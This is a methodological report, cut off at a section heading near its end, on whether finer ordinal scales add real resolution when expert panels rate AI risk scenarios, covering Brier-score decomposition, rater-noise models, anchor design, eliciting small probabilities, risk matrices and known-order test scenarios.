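# Structured expert judgement for AI risk: do finer ordinal scales add real resolution?

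## What an ordinal risk rating is and what counts as resolution

An ordinal risk rating places a risk on one of several ordered levels, such as "low, medium, high" or 1 to 5. People use such ratings when they lack the data to calculate a probability, and experts now rate many risks from artificial intelligence (AI) this way.

A panel might rate AI scenarios on five levels, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. A scenario here is a written description of something that could happen, such as a chatbot helping a criminal group break into a hospital's computers within two years. If the ratings cluster at 3 and 4, an organiser might propose ten levels. The panel could then separate scenarios that now share a 4, but it could also produce 7s and 8s that differ only because one rater was tired. The ratings would be more varied in both cases, so nobody could tell from the ratings alone which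 had happened.

### The vocabulary

An ordinal scale is a set of ordered levels that are not necessarily equally spaced. Level 5 is worse than level 4, and level 4 is worse than level 3, but the step from 4 to 5 may be a thousand times larger than the step from 3 to 4. Renaming the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would preserve their order but could change which set of ratings has the higher mean. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have a higher mean than 2, 2 and 4 under the old names, but a lower mean under the new ones, where the 4 becomes a 10.

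Granularity is the number of levels a scale offers, so the organiser's proposal doubles it. An anchor is the written definition that fixes what a level means. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines "substantial" physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties. Structured expert judgement is a fixed, recorded procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' estimates. In one such procedure, panel members rate alone, read one another's anonymous reasons and then rate again, under rules the organisers wrote down beforehand. The term does not cover informal methods, such as a chair asking around the table and noting a rough consensus.

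Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a judge gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, and ten of them happen, the judge is well calibrated at 20%. Resolution is how much outcome rates differ between scenarios with different ratings. A forecaster who says "30%" every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

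Reliability is the degree to which ratings repeat across raters or occasions. A panel that rates the same scenarios in March and June and gives nearly all of them the same level both times has high reliability. Noise is unwanted variation in ratings of the same scenario, as when one expert gives it a 3 and an equally informed colleague gives it a 4. False precision is a distinction in the ratings that matches no repeatable or real difference between scenarios. If the scenarios rated 7 and 8 swap ratings every time the panel repeats the exercise, the distinction between 7 and 8 is false precision.

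### Levels offered, used and told apart

The proposal for ten levels concerns only how many levels the scale offers. Raters may use fewer than ten, and may be able to distinguish fewer than they use. In one large forecasting tournament, most forecasts fell on a small share of the available levels. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research effort funded by the US intelligence community. The forecasters gave numeric probabilities, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101 levels. But 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five, so about three quarters fell on 21 of the 101 levels.

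Friedman and colleagues estimated how many levels people could tell apart by merging fine levels into fewer and looking for the point at which accuracy suffered. The average "superforecaster" (their name for the top 2% of performers in a year) could reliably separate about 11.3 levels. That number depends somewhat on sample size, because a small loss of accuracy can be detected only when a person has made many forecasts.

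Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, warned that numeric probabilities may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. That ten-point gap is roughly the finest distinction the average superforecaster could make, since eleven equal levels are each about nine percentage points wide. The questions behind that result mostly closed within months.

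Raters may leave a level unused because none of the scenarios belonged there, rather than because of a weakness in their judgement. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), a paper on product ratings, models a customer who has a private value for an item and reports whichever level contains that value. In the model, splitting a level makes a rating more informative, but how much more depends on where the boundaries lie. The analyst learns most from ratings of items whose value is close to a boundary, and very little from ratings of items that nearly everyone would put on the same level. By the same logic, splitting "negligible" in two adds almost nothing for a panel whose scenarios are all close to "severe".

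That model also holds the rater's random error fixed. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) doubt this assumption in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. Someone who can tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-level mood scale may do so less well on twenty levels, and hardly at all on a hundred or a thousand. In their simulations, if the error stays constant, reliability rises with the number of levels and then flattens out. If the error grows with the number of levels, reliability peaks and then falls. Which case applies to a given panel has to be tested, because a panel can use all ten levels of a scale without being able to tell them apart.

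### The Brier score and its three parts

To check whether levels differ in the world as well as on paper, an analyst needs outcomes, meaning a record of which scenarios came true. The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of scenarios, p is the probability assigned to each one, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. To score severity ratings, someone also has to choose a threshold that turns the outcome into a yes or a no, such as whether the incident caused at least 100 casualties. A rating like "high" doesn't specify a probability, so the analyst has to assign one to each level before calculating the score.

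Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which look like this when the scenarios are grouped by level:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − rₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (rₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

For each level k, nₖ is the number of scenarios rated at that level, pₖ is the probability attached to the level, and rₖ is the share of those scenarios that happened. The base rate b is the share of all scenarios that happened. Forecasting papers call the calibration term "reliability", but this report uses "calibration error" because "reliability" can be confused with the repeatability of ratings.

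Suppose a panel rates 100 scenarios. It puts 50 on "low", of which 5 happen, and 50 on "high", of which 25 happen. The event rates are 10% and 50%, and the base rate is 30%. Then:

resolution = 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04

Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution can't exceed this, and would equal it only if every scenario on one level happened and none on the other did. If the analyst reads "low" as 10% and "high" as 50%, calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. If the analyst instead reads "low" as 20% and "high" as 80%, calibration error rises to 0.05 and the Brier score to 0.22, which is worse than the 0.21 from giving every scenario 30%. Resolution is still 0.04 because the panel sorted the scenarios the same way.

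The resolution formula doesn't include p, so an analyst can calculate resolution from levels and outcomes alone, without deciding what "high" means as a number. The result also doesn't depend on the order of the levels. If the scenarios rated "high" had happened 10% of the time and those rated "low" 50% of the time, resolution would still be 0.04, even though the scale would rank the scenarios in reverse. Anyone who uses the formula on risk levels therefore also has to check that the event rates rise with the levels.

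People can become better calibrated with little change in their resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, practised while seeing an image classifier's predictions, and then judged new images without help. Among those who had seen the classifier's original, fairly cautious probabilities, average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose from 0.058 to 0.068, but that rise wasn't clearly distinguishable from the changes in the two comparison groups. They seem to have learned mostly to avoid extreme probabilities. A change of scale could likewise improve a risk panel's Brier score mainly through better calibration, and the overall score wouldn't show that this was the reason.

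### What splitting a level adds

Go back to the 100 scenarios and split "high" into "high" and "very high", with 25 scenarios on each. If both new levels have an event rate of 50%, resolution stays at 0.04 and the panel has gained a word and nothing else. (Half of 25 is 12.5 events, so read these as underlying rates.) If the rates are 40% and 60%, there is a gain:

resolution = 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30)² + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.30)² + 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.045

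When a level splits into equal halves, resolution increases by that level's share of the scenarios times the squared difference between each half's rate and the level's original rate, here 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Because the difference is squared, halving it cuts the gain to a quarter. Rates of 45% and 55%, for example, would give a gain of 0.00125.

When the event rates come from a real sample, even a meaningless split can raise measured resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses resolution as the variance of the event rate across forecasts. Dividing a group in two can raise that variance or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, accordingly describes resolution as something that more bins improve. For example, if an organiser randomly picked 25 of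 the 50 "high" scenarios and relabelled them "very high", the 25 events would divide 10 to 15 between the two labels, or more unevenly, about a quarter of the time.

Siegert describes Ferro and Fricker's correction, which subtracts an estimate of this chance component. With counts of 10 and 15 events, it cuts the gain in the worked example from 0.005 to about 0.0026. With counts of 12 and 13, it would turn a raw gain of 0.0002 into a loss of about 0.0024. The correction isn't exact, but it helps a good deal. In a simulation with 250 forecasts on six levels, repeated 100 times, the ordinary formula overstated a true resolution of 0.029 by about 0.003 on average, and the corrected formula was off by about a tenth of that.

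### Repeating a distinction and tracking a difference

A ten-level scale adds resolution over a five-level one only if raters repeat the finer distinctions, whether the same person rates again or someone else rates independently. The distinctions must also track real differences between the scenarios.

The tests are related because noise reduces resolution. Suppose half of the "high" scenarios have a true event rate of 60% and half have 40%, and each rater puts a scenario on the correct side of the new line three times out of four. Two such raters, working separately, will agree on the side 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The event rates on the two sides of the line will be 55% and 45%. The gain in resolution is then 0.00125, which is a quarter of what the split would have added if every scenario had been placed correctly.

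But raters can apply a distinction with perfect consistency even when it is unrelated to how often the events happen. If every rater always chooses "very high" when the description names a terrorist group and "high" when it says "a malicious actor", agreement is 100%. If the name has no bearing on how often such scenarios happen, both levels have an event rate of 50% and the gain is zero. The raters who agreed only 62.5% of the time were more useful. A vivid phrase, a training session that taught everyone the same wrong rule, or a report that the whole panel read the week before can all produce this kind of agreement. No reliability statistic can detect the problem, because shared mistakes produce the same agreement as shared knowledge.

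For AI risk, tracking is much harder to test than repeatability. More raters or a second session are enough to test repeatability, but testing tracking requires outcomes, and most catastrophic AI scenarios have none to score. The formulas above don't help in that case, because if none of the 100 scenarios happens, the base rate, uncertainty and resolution are all zero, whether the ratings come from a careful ten-level scale or a random number generator. The tournament forecasters answered questions that had to resolve during the study, and the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Experts who rate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback, and as Saeri and colleagues point out, the lack of historical base rates makes these estimates especially hard to calibrate.

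The remaining tests are indirect. An analyst can write two scenarios, one certainly riskier than the other, and check whether raters order them correctly on the finer scale. The analyst can also ask the same experts questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows, or have them rate milder incidents that happen often enough for their frequency to be measured. These tests measure related skills, and skill at rating phishing campaigns may not carry over to catastrophes.

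## Choosing the number of levels and defining them

An organiser has to choose the scale before running any of those tests. Too few levels hide differences that raters can see, and too many add noise. Sun and colleagues use a model that includes both effects and is simple enough to calculate with.

### Impressions and thresholds

In the model, every item has a true value that nobody observes. Sun and colleagues had moods and personality traits in mind, but the true value could just as well be how dangerous an AI scenario is. The rater forms an impression, which is the true value plus a random error, and reports the level it falls in. Thresholds mark where one level ends and the next begins.

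true value: θ ~ N(0, 1)

impression: γ ~ N(θ, σ)

rating: level k, if γ falls between threshold k − 1 and threshold k

The first line means that true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the second, σ is the standard deviation of the rater's error, or noise. If σ is 0.5, a typical error is half as large as the typical gap between a scenario's true value and the average.

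Sun and colleagues space the thresholds evenly between −2 and 2, so a five-level scale has thresholds at −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. On this scale, a scenario with a true value of 0.2 belongs on level 3. A rater with noise of 0.5 will put it on level 3 about 54% of the time, on level 4 about 32% of the time and on level 2 about 11% of the time. On a ten-level scale, the scenario belongs on level 6, and the same rater will choose that level only 31% of the time. However, the steps are half as wide, so a miss by one level matters less. The share of exact hits is therefore a poor way to compare scales of different lengths, and a better measure is how closely the ratings follow the true values.

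Sun and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well ratings put items in the correct order, with 1 meaning the order is entirely correct. They simulated scales of 2 to 100 levels, with noise from 0.1 to 1.0. With constant noise, the correlation rose steeply up to about 4 to 6 levels and flattened somewhere between 5 and 10.

In the simulations with growing noise, which covered 2 to 20 levels, the best number of levels was 7 when noise grew slowly, 5 when it grew moderately and 4 when it grew fast. Averaging three questions instead of using one improved the correlation but did not change the best number of levels.

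Sun and colleagues chose the rates of noise growth for the simulation and didn't measure them in people, so it would be a mistake to read 7, 5 and 4 as recommendations. They warn that other patterns of growth would give other answers. The rates are also quite steep. In all three versions the noise is proportional to the number of levels, so moving from five levels to ten doubles a rater's error in judging the scenario. That is a lot to assume, even if a longer scale plausibly distracts or tires people somewhat.

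### How much extra noise cancels the gain

The model also gives a break-even point, which is more useful to an organiser than a single best number. Suppose the noise is 0.5. The correlation between impressions and true values is then 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.894. Sorting impressions into levels lowers the correlation further, by a factor that depends on the number of levels. Sun and colleagues cite a 1982 calculation by Olsson, Drasgow and Dorans, in which this factor is about 0.945 for 7 levels and 0.999 for 100. So:

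7 levels: 0.894 × 0.945 ≈ 0.845

100 levels: 0.894 × 0.999 ≈ 0.893

Going from 7 levels to 100 therefore raises the correlation by about 0.05, as long as the noise stays at 0.5. If the longer scale increases the noise to about 0.63, the correlation falls back to 0.845, which cancels the gain.

Even that probably overstates the long scale's advantage, because the factors depend on where the thresholds are. With evenly spaced thresholds between −2 and 2, as in the simulation, the factors are about 0.97 and 0.99. The gain is then smaller, and a rise in noise from 0.5 to about 0.55 is enough to cancel it.

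For the panel that wants to go from five levels to ten, the same thresholds give a correlation of about 0.855 with five levels and 0.877 with ten. The break-even noise is about 0.56, so the organiser gains a little if the raters' error grows by less than about 12% and loses if it grows by more. These calculations treat the levels as equally spaced, which may not be true of an ordinal scale. Both the possible gain and the margin for error are small, so a panel that struggles with ten levels can easily end up worse off than with five.

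A panel can also make finer distinctions without finer levels. Two scenarios with true values of 0.1 and 0.3 both fall on level 3 of the five-level scale, but with noise of 0.5, about 27% of raters will put the first on level 4 or 5, against about 42% for the second. With enough raters, the panel's average will therefore differ between the two scenarios. This works only if the raters' errors are independent.

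### What people managed in experiments

The model can't determine how fast noise grows in real people, so that has to be measured in experiments. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 levels, and the last had 101, from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. Participants also gave the place an overall mark out of 100 and rated how well each scale let them express their feelings.

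Preston and Colman's results for eight of the eleven scales were:

| Levels | Correlation between first and second occasion | Correlation with overall mark | "Express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

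Repeatability rose up to 8 or 9 levels and then declined. The drop from 8 or 9 levels to 101 was statistically significant, as were most of the differences between the two shortest scales and those with 6 to 10 levels. But the five-level scale didn't differ significantly from any longer scale. Preston and Colman concluded that 7, 9 or 10 levels are generally preferable and that the popularity of five seems "less justified". Their figures support this only slightly, and none of the differences in the third column was significant.

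The last column gives a reason to be wary of asking raters which scale they want. People felt that 101 levels let them express themselves best, but they repeated their answers less consistently on that scale than on one with 7. If experts on an AI panel complain that five levels are too crude, they may be right, but their complaint isn't evidence that they could use ten reliably.

A larger experiment, reported in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (Simms, Zelazny and colleagues, 2019), supports a shorter scale. More than 1,300 people were divided into groups that answered personality questions with different numbers of levels. Scales with more than six levels had no measurement advantage, and neither did sliders. In the University at Buffalo's press release, *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms said, "Having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates," and that the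 difference between "strongly agree" and "very strongly agree" on a nine-level scale is beyond people's cognitive capacity. The experiment doesn't establish a cognitive limit, because the lack of benefit could also mean that personality questions don't call for finer distinctions.

One experiment, however, favoured the finer scale. In *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to a seven-level scale or a slider from 0 to 100, and analysed 63 and 56 of them respectively. The students first filled in standard mental health questionnaires, then reported 14 feelings on their phones up to six times a day for two weeks. If the slider measured feelings more accurately, its users' average answers should correlate more strongly with the questionnaires, and they did. The average correlation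 was 77% higher with the slider for general symptoms, 44% higher for anxiety, and more than twice as high for stress and depression.

Haslbeck and colleagues also tested whether the fine levels explained the slider group's higher correlations, by merging the slider answers into seven equal levels. If the fine levels were responsible, merging should have brought the correlations down towards those of the seven-level group. It explained none of the gap, although the estimate was imprecise. (Merging did account for much of the difference on some other measures, such as how strongly the feelings correlated with one another.) So the slider group probably gave better answers for some reason other than having 101 levels, or the two small groups differed by chance. One possible reason is that the slider held people's attention better. *Likert Versus Visual Analogue Scales in Ecological Momentary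 Assessment*, by Ulitzsch, Vollbracht and colleagues, reports initial evidence that scales with a few fixed levels are worse at keeping people attentive over many repeated surveys. A panel that rates thirty scenarios in an afternoon might have the same problem, and a livelier format or a break could help more than extra levels.

The participants in these experiments rated their own moods, personalities and shopping trips, which they knew directly. An expert who rates the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has to guess, and much of the error will come from missing evidence, which changing the response format can't fix. The forecasting data are more comparable, but the 11 or so levels found there apply to superforecasters answering short-range questions. Six or seven levels is a reasonable first guess for an AI risk panel. If the organiser wants ten, a pilot in which half the raters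 use each scale would show whether the noise stays under the break-even point.

### Measuring the information in a rating

Psychologists in the 1950s approached the question through information theory, and their measure is still handy because it works for any number of levels. Information transmitted is how much a rating reduces uncertainty about the true level:

information transmitted = H(true level) − H(true level, given the rating)

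H = −Σ p × log₂ p

H is the uncertainty in bits, and p is the probability of each possible true level. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If scenarios are spread evenly over five levels, H is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and a perfect rater transmits all 2.32 bits. With ten levels, H is 3.32 bits, so doubling the number of levels can add at most one bit per rating.

A finer scale adds much less information when raters make mistakes. Suppose each of the five levels splits into a lower and an upper half, and raters always get the original level right but choose the correct half only three times out of four. The split then adds 0.19 bits, compared with a full bit if they always chose the correct half. It adds 0.53 bits if they choose correctly nine times out of ten, and only 0.03 bits at six times out of ten.

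As Preston and Colman recount, Miller argued in 1956 that people can distinguish about seven magnitudes along a single dimension, give or take two, which would limit a rating to about 2.8 bits. Garner suggested in 1960 that ratings carry the most information with more than 20 levels. These claims may conflict less than they seem. If a rater's impressions stay equally accurate, splitting a level can't reduce the information transmitted, so information may peak on a very long scale even though seven or so levels capture nearly all of it. Miller's argument also concerned a single dimension, whereas a scenario about AI-designed pathogens varies in who does it, how, how soon and how many people die, and there's no reason to assume that the same limit applies.

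Like resolution, the measure does not depend on the order of the levels, and chance patterns inflate it when there are few ratings. The formula uses the true level, so an analyst can apply it only to scenarios where that level is already known.

### Writing the anchors

Raters also need to know what the levels mean. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that a label such as "very little" leaves less room for interpretation than an unlabelled 5 on a slider from 0 to 100. Differences in interpretation matter for a risk panel because it compares and combines ratings from different people, though they might not matter much for a mood survey that tracks one person over time.

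Harms from AI range from one death to the death of everyone, which is about ten factors of ten. Levels of equal width are useless over such a range. If five equal levels covered 0 to 8 billion deaths, a pandemic that killed 1.5 billion people would share the lowest level with a single car accident. The usual remedy is ratio steps, where each level starts at a fixed multiple of the one before:

step = (top of range / bottom of range)^(1 / number of levels)

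If five levels cover the range from 1 to 10 billion deaths, each level spans a factor of 100, so the first covers 1 to 99 deaths, the second 100 to 9,999, and so on. With ten levels, each spans a factor of 10. Doubling the number of levels always reduces the factor to its square root.

The size of the steps can then be compared with the accuracy of experts' estimates. Suppose an expert's estimates of a death toll are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten (one standard deviation). A scenario in the middle of a level will then get the correct rating about 68% of the time with steps of 100, and about 38% of the time with steps of 10. If experts' estimates for the same scenario range from 50 deaths to 50,000, as they well might for a new kind of attack, no choice of levels will remove most of the disagreement, and steps of 10 will mostly record it in more detail.

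Some problems with anchors are drafting errors. A scenario with exactly 100 deaths fits neither level if they are "1 to 99 deaths" and "more than 100", and fits both if they are "1 to 100" and "100 to 1,000". Wording such as "at least 100 but fewer than 1,000" avoids both errors. Ratio steps never reach zero, so the scale needs a separate level for scenarios in which nobody dies.

Raters also need to know which death toll to consider. If a scenario has a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 10,000, the most likely toll is zero, the average is 1,000 and the worst case is 10,000. Three experts who agree on every fact could therefore put it on three different levels, and the organiser would mistake the effect of an ambiguous instruction for noise. Adding levels makes this split more visible but doesn't fix it. The anchor has to specify whether it refers to the most likely, average or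 worst plausible outcome, and what period it covers.

Anchors are harder to write when a panel rates different kinds of harm on one scale. The organiser needs separate anchors for deaths, money and perhaps damage to democratic institutions, and each level has to be about equally bad for every kind of harm. A mismatch is easy to create. For example, if the levels for deaths start at 1, 100 and 10,000, and those for financial loss start at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the scale equates each death with $1 million at the first level, $100,000 at the second and $10,000 at the third. This hundredfold fall is probably unintended. Financial risks will look more serious than deaths as the levels rise, however carefully the experts rate them.

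Using the same step in both rows keeps the exchange rate constant, but someone still has to justify the rate. A constant step isn't possible for harms with no natural unit, such as a loss of public trust. An organiser can test the anchors by showing raters two rows' descriptions of the same level, without the level names, and asking which is worse. If nearly everybody picks the same one, the anchors aren't equivalent. Alternatively, the organiser can collect separate ratings for each kind of harm and leave the comparison to whoever uses the results. Splitting levels makes this work harder, since each new level needs a matching definition in every row. The same test applies to the anchors in the 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, which a later section examines.

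### Asking about very small probabilities

Probability scales have the same problem of range, so for rare catastrophes the placement of the levels matters more than their number. A scale of whole percentages can't separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, because both round to zero. A scale with seven tenfold steps, from 1 in 10 million up to certainty, would separate them easily.

How a question is asked can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found this in a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which it publicised in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed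 by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction.

Those answers are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first ones. On a scale with tenfold steps, the median would have dropped about six levels. Changing the scale from five levels to ten could not have had nearly as large an effect.

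FRI introduced the 1-in-X format and the examples of rare events together, though, so we can't tell which one mattered. People who think in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, but people who have just read about lightning and presidents may also see one in several million as a normal answer. Commenters on the announcement suggested separating the two effects, for example by giving the lightning example as 0.0003% or by keeping the 1-in-X format with everyday examples like the roll of a die. We have no particular reason to treat either set of medians as what the public really believes. The difference between them suggests that many respondents had no stable belief at this level of detail and based their answers on how the question was asked.

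Whether experts would shift as much is unknown. In the main tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI and superforecasters gave 0.38%, and both groups answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought the format had probably affected both groups less than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change estimates by a factor of 600. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI later listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among five topics for further research.

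The tournament's participants used very small numbers when the format allowed it. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, 13 of one set of 161 forecasts were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some forecasts were exactly zero, and most of those came from superforecasters. They presumably meant "far too small to worry about", because nobody can be certain that humans will survive. An ordinal scale can handle such answers with an open-ended bottom level, such as "less than 1 in 10 million". This loses the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion, but it's hard to believe anyone can judge that difference. To be safe, an organiser could give each level in both formats ("0.1% to 1%, or 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100") and show every rater the same examples, spread over the whole scale.

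### Combining likelihood and severity

Many organisations rate the likelihood and severity of a risk separately, then look up the pair in a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has a colour, such as green, amber or red, or a score calculated by multiplying the two level numbers. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published proofs about the limits of such grids.

He shows that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one if every red risk must have a higher expected loss (probability times severity) than every green risk. Expected loss changes along the shared edge, so a risk just inside the green cell at the high end has a higher expected loss than a risk just inside the red cell at the low end. A consistent grid therefore needs amber cells between red and green, and an amber risk may be better or worse than many of its neighbours.

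A grid can even put a whole set of risks in reverse order. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, as a share of the worst possible loss, and probability and severity each have two levels, divided at 0.5. The grid rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose also that each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated "low", while a risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.065 and is rated "medium". All the "medium" risks in this set have expected losses below 0.125 and all the "low" ones are above it, so the grid ranks every such pair in the wrong order and does worse than a random ranking would.

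The problem arises because the more likely risks in this group are also less severe. AI risks often follow this pattern, ranging from chatbot errors that happen daily to catastrophes that may never happen.

Splitting each axis into four levels puts the two risks in the example in the correct order. The first is now at level 2 on both axes, for a product of 4, and the second is at levels 3 and 1, for a product of 3. But the same error recurs among risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.375. A risk with 0.1875 on both gets 1 × 1 = 1, while a risk with a probability of 0.325 and a severity of 0.05 gets 2 × 1 = 2, although its expected loss is less than half as large. Each time the number of levels doubles, the error moves to risks with a quarter of the expected loss. Small values still matter, because the catastrophic AI scenarios are the ones with very low probabilities, and an evenly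 spaced scale puts them all in the bottom level.

Ratio steps deal with the low probabilities, but multiplying the level numbers can then rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood level 1 starts at 1 in 100,000, severity level 1 starts at one death, and each further level starts ten times higher. A risk with a 3-in-10,000 chance of 300 deaths has likelihood 2 and severity 3, so its product is 6. A risk with a 3-in-100,000 chance of 30,000 deaths has likelihood 1 and severity 5, so its product is 5. The expected tolls are 0.09 and 0.9 deaths, so multiplying ranks the second risk lower even though its expected toll is ten times higher. Adding the level numbers gives 5 and 6, which is the right order, because each level represents another factor of ten, and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents.

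Adding the two ratings still ranks some risks in the wrong order. A risk can be almost ten times worse than another and still have a sum one lower, if it is near the top of both its levels and the other is near the bottom of both. Doubling the number of levels, so that each spans a factor of about three, would cut the largest such error from a factor of ten to about three. This is a good reason to want the longer scale if the panel can really place scenarios within a factor of three. If it can't, the errors will come from the ratings instead of the grid. In either case, it makes sense to keep both original ratings, since nobody can recover them from the sum.

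## Building test scenarios whose order is known

There are no catastrophes to score the ratings against, so the organiser can mix in test items whose right answer is at least partly known. It's best to write these before the real ratings begin, because anyone who writes them afterwards has seen which scenarios the panel rates differently and may build a test the panel is bound to pass.

| Item | AI example | What it can show | What it can't show |
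|---|---|---|---|
| Known-order pair | A voice-cloning scam robs 1,000 pensioners, or 10,000 | Whether raters respond to a difference that matters | Whether either rating is right |
| Ladder | A chatbot has three safeguards against malware requests, then two, one and none | How small a difference raters notice | Whether they can compare different kinds of risk |
| Hidden repeat | The same hospital attack appears as scenario 4 and scenario 27, in different towns | How often raters separate scenarios that don't differ | Whether consistent ratings track anything real |
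| Calibration question | Will any AI model score above 90% on a named hacking benchmark by 31 March? | Whether events with higher ratings happen more often | Whether the skill carries over to catastrophes |

### Making the order certain

A known-order pair is two scenarios built so that one is certainly riskier, but whether the order is certain depends on what the panel is rating. For example, a scam with at least 10,000 victims does more harm if it happens than one with at least 1,000. But it can't be more likely, because every scam with at least 10,000 victims also has at least 1,000. Raters who judge overall risk could defend either order unless the scenarios give both scams the same likelihood, such as 1 in 100.

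*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has nine scenarios, including two in which the same type of criminal group uses the same kind of ransomware attack, once against small companies and once against large ones. The paper includes both to explore whether AI lets attackers go after bigger, better-defended targets. They would work as a known-order pair for the damage from a successful attack, but not for overall risk, because a large company has more to lose but is also harder to break into.

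Removing a safeguard can go wrong in a similar way. If one chatbot refuses malware requests and reports the user, and another only refuses them, a rater may assume that the company behind the second chatbot has some other protection instead. The scenario writer has to state that everything else is the same.

### When raters see through a pair

If the two versions of the scam appear one after the other, every rater will notice the difference. Someone who gave the first a 6 will give the second a 7, which shows only that they noticed a different number in the scenario. Obvious pairs also favour longer scales unfairly, because a ten-level scale has room for the extra step and a five-level scale may not.

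The organiser can put twenty other scenarios between the two versions and change the setting, but the new details might affect the risk. To cancel out any effect of the town, the organiser can show half the raters the large scam in Leeds and the small one in Bristol, and show the other half the reverse.

Another option is to show each rater only one version. This hides the pair completely, but separate groups can reverse an order that no individual would get wrong. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was on a scale from 1 to 10. One group gave 9 a mean rating of 5.13, while another gave 221 a mean rating of 3.10. He thought people were comparing 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, blame the 1–10 scale and the instructions instead.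 Concrete anchors and a few sample scenarios that everybody rates should make such reversals less likely.

### A ladder of hacking tasks

A ladder extends a pair of scenarios to a series of several in a known order. Raters who can tell the top scenario from the bottom one may fail to tell neighbouring scenarios apart, and the distance at which they start to fail indicates how fine a scale they can use.

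Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used something close to a set of scenarios with a known order. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, and ordered them by how long the fastest human team took, from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, cybersecurity experts imagined an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using it would succeed in creating malware. The experts knew that the chance without AI was 25%.

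Five experts gave final estimates for each of the first four tasks. All five experts' estimates rose from the first task to the second and from the third to the fourth. But from the second task (42 minutes) to the third (123 minutes), only two experts' estimates rose, while two fell and one stayed the same.

A flaw in the ladder may explain this apparently poor discrimination. One expert thought the third task was more tedious than the second but required less creativity. Another worried that solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. The tasks were ordered by solve time, which usually rises with difficulty, so their order wasn't certain in the way that 10,000 victims are certainly more than 1,000.

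The tasks also appeared in order of solve time, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. Shuffling the tasks would remove that cue.

### Hidden repeats

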